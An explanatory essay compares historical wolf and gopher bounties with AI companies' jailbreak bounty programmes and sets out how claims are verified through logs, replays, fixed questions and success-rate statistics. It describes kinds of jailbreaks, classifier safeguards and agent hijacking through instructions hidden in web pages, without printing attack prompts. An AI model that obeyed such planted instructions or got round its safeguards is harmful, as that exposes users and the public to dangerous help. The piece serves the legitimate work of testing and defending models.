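# Verifying bounty claims: wolf bounties, payments for heads, and reported AI jailbreaks

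## What a bounty pays for and how a claim can be false

A bounty is a payment promised to anyone who does a specified thing and proves it. American colonies and states used bounties for more than three centuries to get rid of wolves, and AI companies now use them to learn how people get round the safeguards on their models. The payer wants fewer wolves near the sheep, or fewer working ways past the safeguards, but cannot buy either result directly. Instead, the payer buys a token, which is whatever the claimant (the person asking for the money) hands over as proof, such as a wolf's head or scalp, or the transcript of a conversation with a chatbot.

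In *The Bounty System in Iowa*, a history of that state's payments for wolves, foxes, gophers and other animals, Waller and Errington (1961) attributed the difficulty of checking claims to the fact that a bounty rewards "a usually unwitnessed act". They doubted that any law could remove fraud from such an arrangement. A scalp does not show where or when the animal died, or whether it was living wild. They noted that the county had only the claimant's oath as evidence on those points.

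The payer may not get what they want even when the token is genuine. Waller and Errington thought much of Iowa's bounty money went on surplus animals and that hunting made little difference to the number of foxes in the state. Whether a bounty is good policy is mostly separate from whether a given claim is true, but both questions arise when claimants start managing the supply of wolves.

### Wolves, heads and AI models

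*Property in Wolves* (Whiteley, 2023) dates the first American wolf bounties to the early 1630s, in Massachusetts and Virginia, and traces later ones into the mid-twentieth century. Legislators wanted to make the land safe for livestock. Trappers hunted beavers without a bounty, but wolf fur sold for too little to make people hunt as many wolves as legislators wanted. Whiteley treats a bounty law as the government's standing offer to pay anyone who killed a wolf within its terms. Towns also offered bounties. In the 1640s, a hunter in Ipswich, Massachusetts, had to nail the wolf's head to the town meeting-house and tell the constable before collecting, according to Historic Ipswich's *Killing Wolves*.

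In 1856, during a war with Native peoples around Puget Sound, the authorities in Washington Territory paid for human heads.

The AI programmes are a few years old. They grew out of the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws. Those bounties continue alongside the AI programmes. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the one run by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Bounties on the behaviour of AI models are separate. In July, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty on biology-related jailbreaks into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles bounty claims for many companies. AI companies also fund prizes for contests in which a third party sets the targets.

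### What a jailbreak is and why companies buy reports of them

A company that sells access to an AI model uses safeguards to keep the model from helping with certain tasks, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model released that June, describes several layers of safeguards. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block the exchange when a request or an answer looks harmful. Finally, it analyses patterns of misuse after the fact.

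A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its makers built safeguards to block. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock, partly because of how companies set their classifiers. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers too cautious, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone can therefore get past a classifier without getting anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks something specific that the company did want to block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

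"A whole set" is hard to check, so companies use a test instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for instance, defined a universal jailbreak as a single prompt that got answers to all five of the company's biology questions. Passing that test is already an indirect measure of what the company cares about, just as a scalp is an indirect measure of a flock's safety.

Some programmes and contests pay for exploits, which are working uses of a flaw in a system. With AI, this increasingly means hijacking an agent, a model that browses the web or takes other actions on someone's behalf. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, explains that the attacker usually hides instructions in a web page or forum post that the agent will come across during its task, and hopes the agent will follow them.

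Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks because it would like to hear about the serious ones before anyone uses them to do harm. It concedes that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes one of its early efforts, in which the company gave invited researchers access to unreleased safeguards so that they could look for flaws before the launch. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a similar effort to stress-test the stricter protections that Anthropic labels ASL-3.

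The company can also use a good report to improve its safeguards, whereas a county clerk had no comparable use for a wolf's head and got rid of it. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic used their report to train a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The Amazon researchers were not claiming a bounty, but the bounties are meant to attract reports like theirs.

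### Six ways a claim can fail

Waller and Errington could draw on county accounts and on what local officials remembered. Much less information is available about AI claims. Companies publish their rules but say little about the reports they reject, and OpenAI requires participants in its biology programme to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the AI examples for several kinds of failure have to be hypothetical.

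An invented claim is a report of something that never happened or does not work. Waller and Errington wrote that some bounty hunters sewed together false wolf and coyote scalps from the pelts of similar animals. A hypothetical AI counterpart would be a claimant who fabricates a transcript of a model giving forbidden instructions. In the rules for its separate bounty on software flaws, Anthropic reserves the right to close false-positive reports that come from automated scanners or that an AI wrote. A person who forwards one of these reports may not be lying, and may well believe it.

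A duplicate claim reports, knowingly or not, a success that another claimant has already reported. Wolf bounties left little room for this, since two hunters could not both present the same head. The nearest historical equivalent is a dispute over whose wolf it was. Around 1800, as Whiteley recounts, Vermont's legislators made anyone who took a wolf from another person's trap pay the owner thirty dollars, which was more than the bounty itself. With jailbreaks, duplication can happen without theft. If, hypothetically, two researchers working independently had found the same universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme, where the full reward was for the first to clear all five questions, the slower one would have had no claim to the full reward, despite doing the same work just as honestly.

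A claim is recycled when someone presents an old or already paid success as new. One Iowa auditor remembered seeing the same wolf pelt three times. The AI version, again hypothetical, is a claimant who collects for a prompt, waits a few months, rewords it and sends it in again. It is less clear whether sending the prompt to a different company counts as recycling. A second county that pays for a used scalp gets nothing for its money, but two companies whose models share a weakness each have something to fix, and Anthropic tells researchers who report software flaws that they may report similar ones elsewhere.

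Other claims describe a real success that falls outside the terms of the offer because the place, date or target is wrong. County officials in southern Iowa suspected people of collecting bounties on foxes from Missouri and Kansas. In 1866, Minnesota required claimants to swear that they had taken the wolf within the previous twenty days. Most wrong targets were dogs. Story County, Iowa, paid $383.20 in wolf bounties in 1937. Errington was then regularly watching most of the good game land in about half the county, and he had not seen signs even of coyotes. Dog pelts seemed the most likely explanation, though Errington and Waller allowed that some of the animals might have come from elsewhere.

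AI programmes also limit the place, time and target of a valid claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered that model only inside Codex Desktop, one of the company's apps, and OpenAI set July 27, 2026 as the last day of testing. A researcher who broke the same model in an ordinary chat window, or in August, would have had a genuine jailbreak but no valid claim. People sometimes get a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives it, but Anthropic does not count this as a cybersecurity risk because it publishes those prompts itself.

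Farmed claims are harder to object to because the success is real and appears to be within the rules. The claimant has bred, spared, planted or split up the target to earn more bounties. Professional hunters in early twentieth-century Iowa took some of the pups and the males and left a breeding stock for the following year, which people called wolf-farming. A 1799 law for the Northwest Territory, the region north-west of the Ohio River, had already required claimants to swear that they had not spared a female wolf to increase the breed. Someone who has found one broad jailbreak method could farm it by splitting it into five narrow ones and filing five reports.

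The last kind of false claim overstates the severity of a real success, which is worth less than the claimant says. Around 1900, Texas paid five dollars for a wolf and fifty cents for a coyote, so anyone who passed a coyote off as a wolf could earn ten times as much.

The best-documented dispute over the severity of an AI jailbreak concerns the Amazon report, although nobody had asked for a bounty. After the US government learned of the report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report.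 The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low severity rating, and it reported these test results itself. Still, the test it describes is sensible, and others with access to those models could repeat it.

Severity is also less stable for a jailbreak than for a wolf. A wolf's rate depended on whether it was an adult when it died, which could not change later. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A claimant could therefore describe a finding accurately but overstate its severity because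 other tools can now do the same thing.

### A head and a piece of information

Each wolf has only one head, so an official who has paid for it can prevent anyone from collecting on it again by properly burning it or cropping its ears. A jailbreak is information, so the claimant still has it after handing it over and can easily send it to others. Someone else may also have found it independently. The text of a prompt doesn't show how many copies exist. The company can't destroy them all, but it can change its safeguards so that the method stops working, which makes every copy useless, at least against that model.

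Unlike a stored wolf's scalp, a working jailbreak is also risky to keep, because a criminal could copy it and use it. This is presumably one reason OpenAI uses non-disclosure agreements.

In return, the company can repeat the reported act, which no justice of the peace could do. A replay is a second run of a reported jailbreak or exploit under the payer's own control, and it largely answers the complaint about unwitnessed acts. But some jailbreaks succeed only after many tries, so one failed replay does not show that the claimant made the story up. Payers can also arrange to watch from the start, as Ipswich could hardly have done with its wolf kills. The Gray Swan contest that Kahn described takes place in simulated environments where the organisers build the setting and monitor what an agent does.

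A successful replay shows that the method works, but not who found it, whether the company has already paid for it under another wording, or whether the claimant has four more versions ready to submit. Duplicate, recycled and farmed claims all replay as well as original ones. An Iowa auditor who was handed a scalp had to worry about whether it came from a wolf and which side of the county line the animal had died on. Once a replay has worked, an AI company's remaining doubts are mostly about how the report relates to other reports, and it has to check its own files to settle them.

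## Deciding what counts and what proof to require

Before anyone can check a claim, the payer has to specify which acts earn money and what the claimant must hand over. Some sensible rules give officials no way to check whether a claim meets them. In 1799, according to Waller and Errington, legislators in the Northwest Territory told counties to pay only for kills within six miles of a settlement, presumably because wolves further away did not threaten sheep. A justice of the peace could not tell from a wolf's head how far from a settlement the animal had been killed.

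A good token is hard to get without doing the act, and each act yields only one. It also shows what the claimant hit, and an official can inspect and store it cheaply. American legislators tried several parts of the wolf as tokens, but none had all these qualities.

### Heads, scalps, skins and feet

A whole head is close to ideal proof. Nobody can get a wolf's head without a dead wolf, each wolf has only one, and the muzzle, teeth and ears help an official tell a wolf from a dog. But heads are heavy and they rot. Hampton, in what is now New Hampshire, kept them outdoors. Lane Memorial Library's *An Enemy to Be Met* reproduces the settlers' vote of January 1645, which promised ten shillings to any townsman who killed a wolf and nailed its head to "a little red oake" by the meeting-house. Anyone who came to a meeting could see the heads the town was paying for, which was probably a fair check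 in a small place.

Officials had only the claimant's oath as evidence of where and when the wolf was killed, so the oath's wording mattered. The Minnesota Legislature's *An Act to Amend Sections One and Four of Chapter Thirty-Nine* (1881) required a claimant to bring the county auditor the wolf's head, "with the ears and scalp thereon entire", within twenty days of the kill. Officials in some places cropped a head's ears after paying for it, so whole ears suggested that nobody had paid yet. Requiring the scalp to be attached also stopped a claimant from selling it to one county and the rest of the head to another.

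The same act paid five dollars for a wolf that died between November and April and three dollars for one that died in the warmer half of the year. A head is weak evidence of the month of death, and the claimant had to swear only that the wolf had died in that county within the past twenty days. Someone who killed a wolf on October 25 and brought in the head on November 5 could swear this truthfully, so the auditor would have to ask for the exact date and trust the answer to decide which bounty was due.

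Iowa's territorial legislators accepted scalps as proof from 1840. A scalp is easier to carry and burn than a head, but it shows less of the animal. In 1844 they set different rates for timber wolves and coyotes, and for adults and young, so a justice of the peace had to judge species and age from a piece of skin. An adult coyote and a young timber wolf, which could be about the same size, both earned a dollar, so confusing them cost the county nothing. Soon after 1858 the legislators cut the rate to a dollar for every animal on the list, and Iowa's bounty laws never again separated wolves from coyotes. Waller and Errington attribute the change to strained county budgets, but it also relieved officials of a judgement that many of them could not make well.

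In 1892 Iowa brought back a higher rate for adults, five dollars compared with two for a pup, and required the whole skin as proof. A whole skin shows the animal's size and is harder than a scalp to counterfeit or turn into two claims. In South Dakota around 1920, claimants had to bring in a coyote's lips, and some stretched the lips so they could cut them twice and collect two bounties.

The law required skins, but county auditors preferred scalps. Skins were awkward to handle and hard to get rid of, especially once courthouses no longer had furnaces or wood stoves to burn them in. Strict rules are often weakened this way. Legislators had chosen the better proof, but claimants dealt with the auditors, who had to store it and chose what was more convenient.

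Convenience mattered even more for small animals. From 1907, Iowa let counties pay ten cents for a pocket gopher if the claimant presented its forefeet. Nearly two-thirds of the $2.1 million that Iowa paid in bounties between 1909 and 1937 went on gophers. At ten cents or less each, that is more than thirteen million animals, too many for courthouses to take in whole. The forefeet are a reasonable choice because a pocket gopher has unusually large digging claws, but the official has to count two feet as one gopher.

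In 1909 Kansas paid a cent for a crow's egg. According to KSGenWeb's summary of the law, a county owed five cents for each "crow, or crow's head", so a careless clerk might have paid once for the head and again for the rest of the bird. The clerk also had to recognise a crow's egg. In Iowa some claimants passed off the heads and feet of blackbirds as those of young crows.

A token is useful as proof only if someone can identify it. An article in Utah Digital Newspapers about frauds in the state's bounties on hides blamed "a cumbrous and foolish law" rather than the county clerk, who could hardly be expected to become an expert on the hides of wild animals. The clerk had treated the certificates as a minor detail of the office and left them to a deputy.

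### Prompts, transcripts and account logs

The simplest thing for an AI company to ask for is the prompt, the text the claimant typed. A prompt proves nothing until someone runs it, but a claimant cannot fake one that works. Under its rules for software flaws, Anthropic pays for a report only if it can reproduce the problem from it. The company also asks people who email it about jailbreaks to include enough detail to reproduce them. However, nothing in a prompt links it to a particular person or occasion.

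Anyone with a text editor can fake a transcript of a model's answers, and faking a screenshot is not much harder. Someone can also submit a misleading transcript in good faith. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as evidence of having bypassed its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

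The screenshots show what is wrong with the token, although they were not a bounty claim. Anthropic had set up Fable 5 to send sensitive questions automatically to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a person could easily screenshot an answer from Opus 4.8 and believe that Fable 5 had written it. That may or may not have happened here. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no successful attack, but outsiders could not repeat the review.

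A review like that depends on account logs, which are the company's own records of who sent what to which model and when. Unlike a wolf's head, logs record when and where the act happened, so the company doesn't have to rely on an oath. The claimant also cannot alter them. The difficulty is finding the right entries among everyone else's traffic. Anthropic handles this in its software programme by requiring researchers to sign up with a special HackerOne email address and add a line with their HackerOne name to every request.

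Logs also reveal people who joined for something other than the bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of Anthropic's safeguards, counts queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests blocked. Someone who was rarely blocked may have just been enjoying free access to the model. Anthropic later replaced general credits with access to one designated model, partly to prevent this.

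Logs have two weaknesses as proof. The company holds them, so a claimant who disputes its reading can offer only a private copy of the conversation, which is just another transcript. Logs also record which account sent a prompt but not where the sender got it, which might have been a forum. For this, Anthropic relies on something close to the old oath. Anyone who submits a report on a software flaw thereby declares that they are the rightful author of the work.

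### Secret strings

Payers can avoid some of these problems by planting the token themselves. The payer generates a long random string and puts it somewhere that only a successful attack can reach, such as a file that an AI agent has been told to keep private. The claimant then hands in the string, and a computer compares it with the original. Organisers of computer-security contests have long used this method and call the string a flag. The nearest equivalent for wolves would have been a county that tagged a particular wolf in advance and paid only for that tag.

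If the string is long enough, a claimant has almost no chance of guessing it. A string of 16 characters, each a random letter or digit, has 36 to the power of 16 possibilities, or about 8 million billion billion. A million guesses would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of including the right one. Checking a claim takes almost no effort, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was detailed or dangerous.

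The string can still leak. If all participants are looking for the same string, the first to find it can share it with friends, so a careful organiser gives each participant a different one. Someone might also get the string from a badly secured server without using the AI model. The string proves only that a secret got out, so the payer still needs the prompt or the logs to learn how.

Secret strings work best for verifying exploits. OpenAI (2026) runs a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays, among other things, for text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak their sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. An organiser could test such a claim by putting a random string in an invented user's mailbox and checking whether the agent sends it out.

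Planted secret strings are poorly suited to verifying jailbreaks. When a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the harm is in the explanation, which contains no such string. An organiser could tell a model to guard a password and pay people who extract it, but this would test whether the model keeps passwords and might show very little about its safeguards on biology. Companies therefore mostly rely on a fixed set of test questions for jailbreaks.

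### Fixed questions

With fixed questions, the company chooses in advance questions the model should refuse, and the claimant has to get the model to answer them. A claimant cannot forge the result if the company itself asks the model the questions. But the questions are only a sample of what the safeguards should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

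A mediocre method is less likely to pass when there are more questions. If a method has a 70% chance of working on any one question, and the questions are independent, it would clear five questions about 17% of the time and ten questions about 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). In practice, questions differ a lot in difficulty. In the Anthropic programme that Sharma and colleagues describe, more than thirty reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest, so swapping one question for another could matter more than adding several.

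Claimants can also fit a method to the particular questions. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions in a later round and gave participants the old ones to practise on. A stricter payer could withhold a few questions until it checks a claim. Claimants might reasonably object, because they could no longer tell before submitting whether they had won.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

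The published terms of the programmes differ mostly in how hard the test is and in what a partial success earns.

| Programme | Test | Top reward | Lesser rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | One prompt, ten questions, clean chat | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (September 2025) | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts; others at OpenAI's discretion |
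| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One prompt, five questions, clean chat, no moderation | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (July 2026) | OpenAI's predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic, private programme (2024) | Ten questions | $15,000 | Rising with the number of questions answered |
| Anthropic, public challenge (February 2025) | Eight levels | $20,000 | $10,000 for clearing all levels without a universal jailbreak |
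| Anthropic, private programme (May 2025) | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 | None announced |
| Anthropic, campaigns in Cunningham and colleagues | Eight questions | $25,000 to $35,000 | Rising with the number of questions answered |

When OpenAI opened its bounty on ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that takes actions for its user, claimants had to get ten questions answered with one prompt in a clean chat. A "clean chat" is a new conversation with nothing before the prompt. Without that condition, a claimant could spend an hour leading the model towards an answer and then present the last message as though it alone had produced the result. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the prompt must not set off moderation. OpenAI did not explain why, but the reason is probably that a prompt that alerts the company has got past only some of its safeguards,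 even if the model answers.

Both rounds in 2025 offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI dropped that prize from the terms for GPT-5.5 and cut the number of questions to five. Any award for someone with five narrow jailbreaks, one for each question, was now at OpenAI's discretion.

In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its biology reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. The programme is now permanent, and OpenAI tells participants about later changes of scope. It has kept its discretion over partial wins. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will pay $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its software, well above the biology reward.

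OpenAI's announcements for GPT-5.5 and for the permanent programme do not say whether anyone won an earlier round. Participants cannot easily reveal this either, because the non-disclosure agreement covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because the test had proved too hard for the original sum, or only because it valued the information more.

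### Anthropic's programmes and its public challenge

In August 2024 Anthropic announced rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues describe one such programme. The company invited 405 people from 800 applications, and about 183 took an active part. To be paid, a participant had to get the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports submitted met that threshold.

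Anthropic nevertheless paid out $95,000, because it scaled the reward to the number of questions answered. A participant with six answers could expect a proportional payment without relying on anyone's generosity. But proportional pay also rewards people for stopping early. In later rounds, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic shifted money from attacks that answered few questions to universal ones. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each further answer that had at least three-quarters of the detail of the unguarded model's answer.

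One report in the first programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic investigated. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but Anthropic had made a mistake in connecting it to the model, so participants still received a little more text after an answer was flagged. The participant had found a fault, but not in the classifiers that Anthropic was trying to test. The published rule required answers to ten questions and did not distinguish faults in the classifiers from faults in the system around them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that companies should test that system as well as the classifier itself.

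Anthropic also wanted to know how many hours people had spent, but it could not fully determine this from its logs. It paid active participants $50 for each survey they answered and told them that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. Separating payment from a fact the company could not check was sensible, and the opposite of Minnesota's seasonal rate. In the later rounds, participants had to document how they had developed each attack and estimate how long it took, and these accounts were also self-reported.

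The February 2025 challenge was open to anyone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes it as a week-long demonstration with eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The company offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. All 339 passed the first level. Nobody passed the eighth level for five days, and then four participants did in the last two.

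An automated grader judged each level as the participant played, so it was fairly easy to decide who had passed. Deciding who had used a universal jailbreak took more judgement. Anthropic gave the $20,000 to a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, and the $10,000 to Valen Tagliabue, who was the first to clear all the levels. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method "borderline-universal". Senft-Grupp changed the prompt substantially for some questions and gave the model parts of the answer for the last one. The company decided that the remaining successful entrant, Andres Aldana, had not met its definition of universal.

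Under the announced rules, Senft-Grupp and Aldana had won nothing. Anthropic paid them anyway, bringing the total to $55,000, including $25,000 it had never promised. This was generous and probably kept some skilled people on good terms with the company. It also shows how much a payer may have to decide after the fact when the rules include a word like "universal", even if they also include a numbered list of levels.

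In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for the private bounty on its ASL-3 protections. When that programme ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began to accept reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks that people had found on social media or forums. A company learns as much from a jailbreak that somebody else invented, provided it still works, whereas a county would have had no good reason to pay for wolves that were found dead.

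In the campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues cover, participants found between one and four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions on each of two earlier versions of the safeguards. They found none on two later versions. But specialists working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in one of these later versions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because the people who could find something may not have applied.

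In Anthropic's newest programme, which Quartz (2026) reported at the start of July, researchers can submit jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic promises to review submissions, but its announcement does not mention a price. The company published lists of what its classifiers should and should not stop, rather than a fixed set of questions. The classifiers should completely block help with ransomware or with sabotaging a power supply, for example, but allow debugging and explaining old vulnerabilities, so getting the model to do either of those does not demonstrate a jailbreak.

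Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but is content for it to find the rest. A checker therefore can't decide from the report alone whether a claim about finding vulnerabilities counts, and also has to know what the other models can do.

### Other companies

Many AI companies have never offered to pay for jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no such bounty. Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, and Google's programme for abuse of its products excluded jailbreaks.

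Google has since expanded its AI bounties. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported in October 2025 that the company now sorts AI flaws into eight categories and pays up to $30,000. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products over about two years, and two of its managers admitted that it had not always been clear what those rewards covered.

Companies agree more about what to exclude. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers that are already available online and anything the company already knows about. OpenAI's public safety bounty leaves jailbreaks to the private programmes, and lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it will not pay for. These rules are useful because a checker can apply them in a few minutes with a search engine. They are less clear when the information is public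 but scattered and the model helps by putting it together.

### Five imaginary reports

Suppose five people send reports to OpenAI in May 2026, under the GPT-5.5 terms it published in April. All five had joined the programme and signed the agreement, and they used GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, as the rules required. The top reward is still $25,000.

Ana uses the same prompt in a new chat for each of the five questions and gets a full answer every time without setting off moderation, as the terms require. If the prompt also works for OpenAI, and nobody reported a universal jailbreak before her, she gets the $25,000. Her screenshots don't affect the decision, because OpenAI can run the prompt and look up her chats.

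Ben's prompt works in the same way on four questions, but the model refuses the fifth. He has not met the test, so the terms give him no right to any money. OpenAI may give him a smaller award, but he has to wait to find out. Under the proportional scheme that Anthropic used in 2024, he could have roughly predicted his payment.

Chloe has answers to all five questions, but she used a different prompt for each, so she also fails the rule requiring a single prompt. The previous autumn, she would have won $10,000 if she had been the first to clear all ten GPT-5 questions, even with a different prompt for each. Now OpenAI can decide whether to pay her, too. It might well do so, because five separate weaknesses are worth knowing about.

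Dev's single prompt gets all five answers, but it triggers moderation just after the last one appears on the screen. Although he has read all five, he still fails, because the rule concerns whether the prompt triggers moderation. The checker should confirm this from OpenAI's logs, since Dev could have left the warning out of his transcript, perhaps without realising that it mattered. The delay may itself be a fault, in which case somebody should report it to the engineers, regardless of the bounty decision.

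Elif's claim is the hardest to decide. She has a template that she calls one prompt, but she rewrites a paragraph of it for each question, and for the fifth she includes part of the answer. OpenAI's published terms do not specify how much a claimant may change a prompt before it counts as a different one. A strict checker would count five different texts as five prompts and treat her like Chloe, while a lenient one would say that the method is the same and that every prompt has to change a little to include a new question.

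The fifth question should probably decide the claim. If Elif already had to know part of the answer, the method would be less useful to someone who knew none of it, and that is the person the safeguards are meant to stop. The checker should refuse the full reward and recommend a partial one, much as Anthropic did with Senft-Grupp. OpenAI could then add a sentence to the rules saying that the prompt must stay the same apart from the question itself, so that the next claimant with a template knows whether it qualifies.

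## Testing whether a reported jailbreak works

Suppose a claimant sends in a prompt and a transcript in which the model answers a forbidden question. The checker first finds the conversation in the company's logs, then replays the prompt several times on the same version of the model and grades the answers. Finally, the checker compares the answers with what someone could get from a model without safeguards or from a web search. It makes sense to do the quick steps first, because searching the logs may take minutes, whereas a specialist could spend an afternoon deciding whether an answer about pathogens is correct.

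### Checking the transcript against the logs

The checker looks up the claimant's account at the stated time and compares the logged answer with the transcript. If the wording differs, someone has probably edited the transcript. If the conversation isn't there, the claimant may have invented it or may have used another account, so it is worth asking the claimant once before rejecting the report. The log also records which model answered, which was disputed in the case of the Fable 5 screenshots.

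Transcripts usually leave out failed attempts, but the logs include them. These failures matter because someone who sent a prompt 300 times and submitted the one good answer has a much less reliable method than someone who succeeded on the first try. Nobody counted a wolf hunter's missed shots, since they made no difference to whether the wolf was dead.

### Replaying on the right version

A replay should use the same model version, app and settings as the original. Temperature is an important setting because it controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so ten replays reveal little more than one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, therefore tested two of their three models at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer.

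The replay should also go through the system that ordinary users reach, because faults in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, as Cunningham and colleagues found.

A replay can fail even if the claimant was honest. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard set of jailbreak tests, could not reproduce some published success rates. Studies differ in their models, settings, graders and definitions of success. A checker whose replay fails should ask the claimant for the exact settings and try again.

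The company may also have changed the model or its safeguards since the report. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, left out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. After an update, a failed replay could mean the jailbreak never worked or has stopped working. The company can tell which if it keeps a copy of each version, including the classifiers and the system prompt, until it has resolved every report about that version. Without a copy, the log can show that the prompt worked once, but not how often it would have worked.

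OpenAI stopped accepting jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in its biology programme after July 27, 2026. A jailbreak reported on July 26 would still have met the deadline, so the checker would have needed access to GPT-5.5 to test it, perhaps weeks later.

It seems fairest to base payment on whether the prompt works on the version the claimant attacked. Otherwise a company could use the report to fix the problem, replay the prompt on the repaired system and refuse to pay because it no longer worked. The checker should also replay the prompt on the current version, so the engineers know whether the problem still needs fixing.

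### Why one success is weak evidence

Because a model's output is partly random, the model may refuse a prompt 99 times and answer it on the hundredth. If a prompt works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 tries. A patient claimant can therefore get a genuine transcript of a success from a prompt that nearly always fails.

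Researchers have misled themselves by comparing jailbreak methods that were given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which one method had an 89% success rate and its rival 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each question and counted as successful if the best answer passed, while the rival had one attempt. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

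They also asked an older model, Llama 2 7B, 160 supposedly forbidden questions without a jailbreak. They asked each question 50 times at a high temperature, and for 83% of the questions at least one answer passed. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different grader. Some of the questions were fairly harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

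Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. None succeeded when asked once, but when each was asked 100 times, half got an answer that passed a grader that checked for specific and convincing content.

A checker should also send the forbidden question by itself, as many times as the claimant's prompt. If the plain question gets answered about as often, the claimant's prompt has contributed nothing. The claimant has still shown that the model's refusals are unreliable, which the company needs to know.

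### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI pays for agent hijacks only if they are "reproducible at least 50% of the time", but it does not say in its announcement how many replays to run. Suppose the checker runs ten and requires at least five successes. If each replay independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten replays succeed. Adding this up for k from five to ten gives the chance of passing.

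An attack with a true success rate of 60% passes about 83% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% passes about 15% of the time. The checker would therefore turn away roughly one in six of the 60% attacks, although they satisfy the rule. More replays help, as long as the true rate is not too close to 50%:

| True success rate | Passes with 5 of 10 | Passes with 10 of 20 | Passes with 50 of 100 |
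|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

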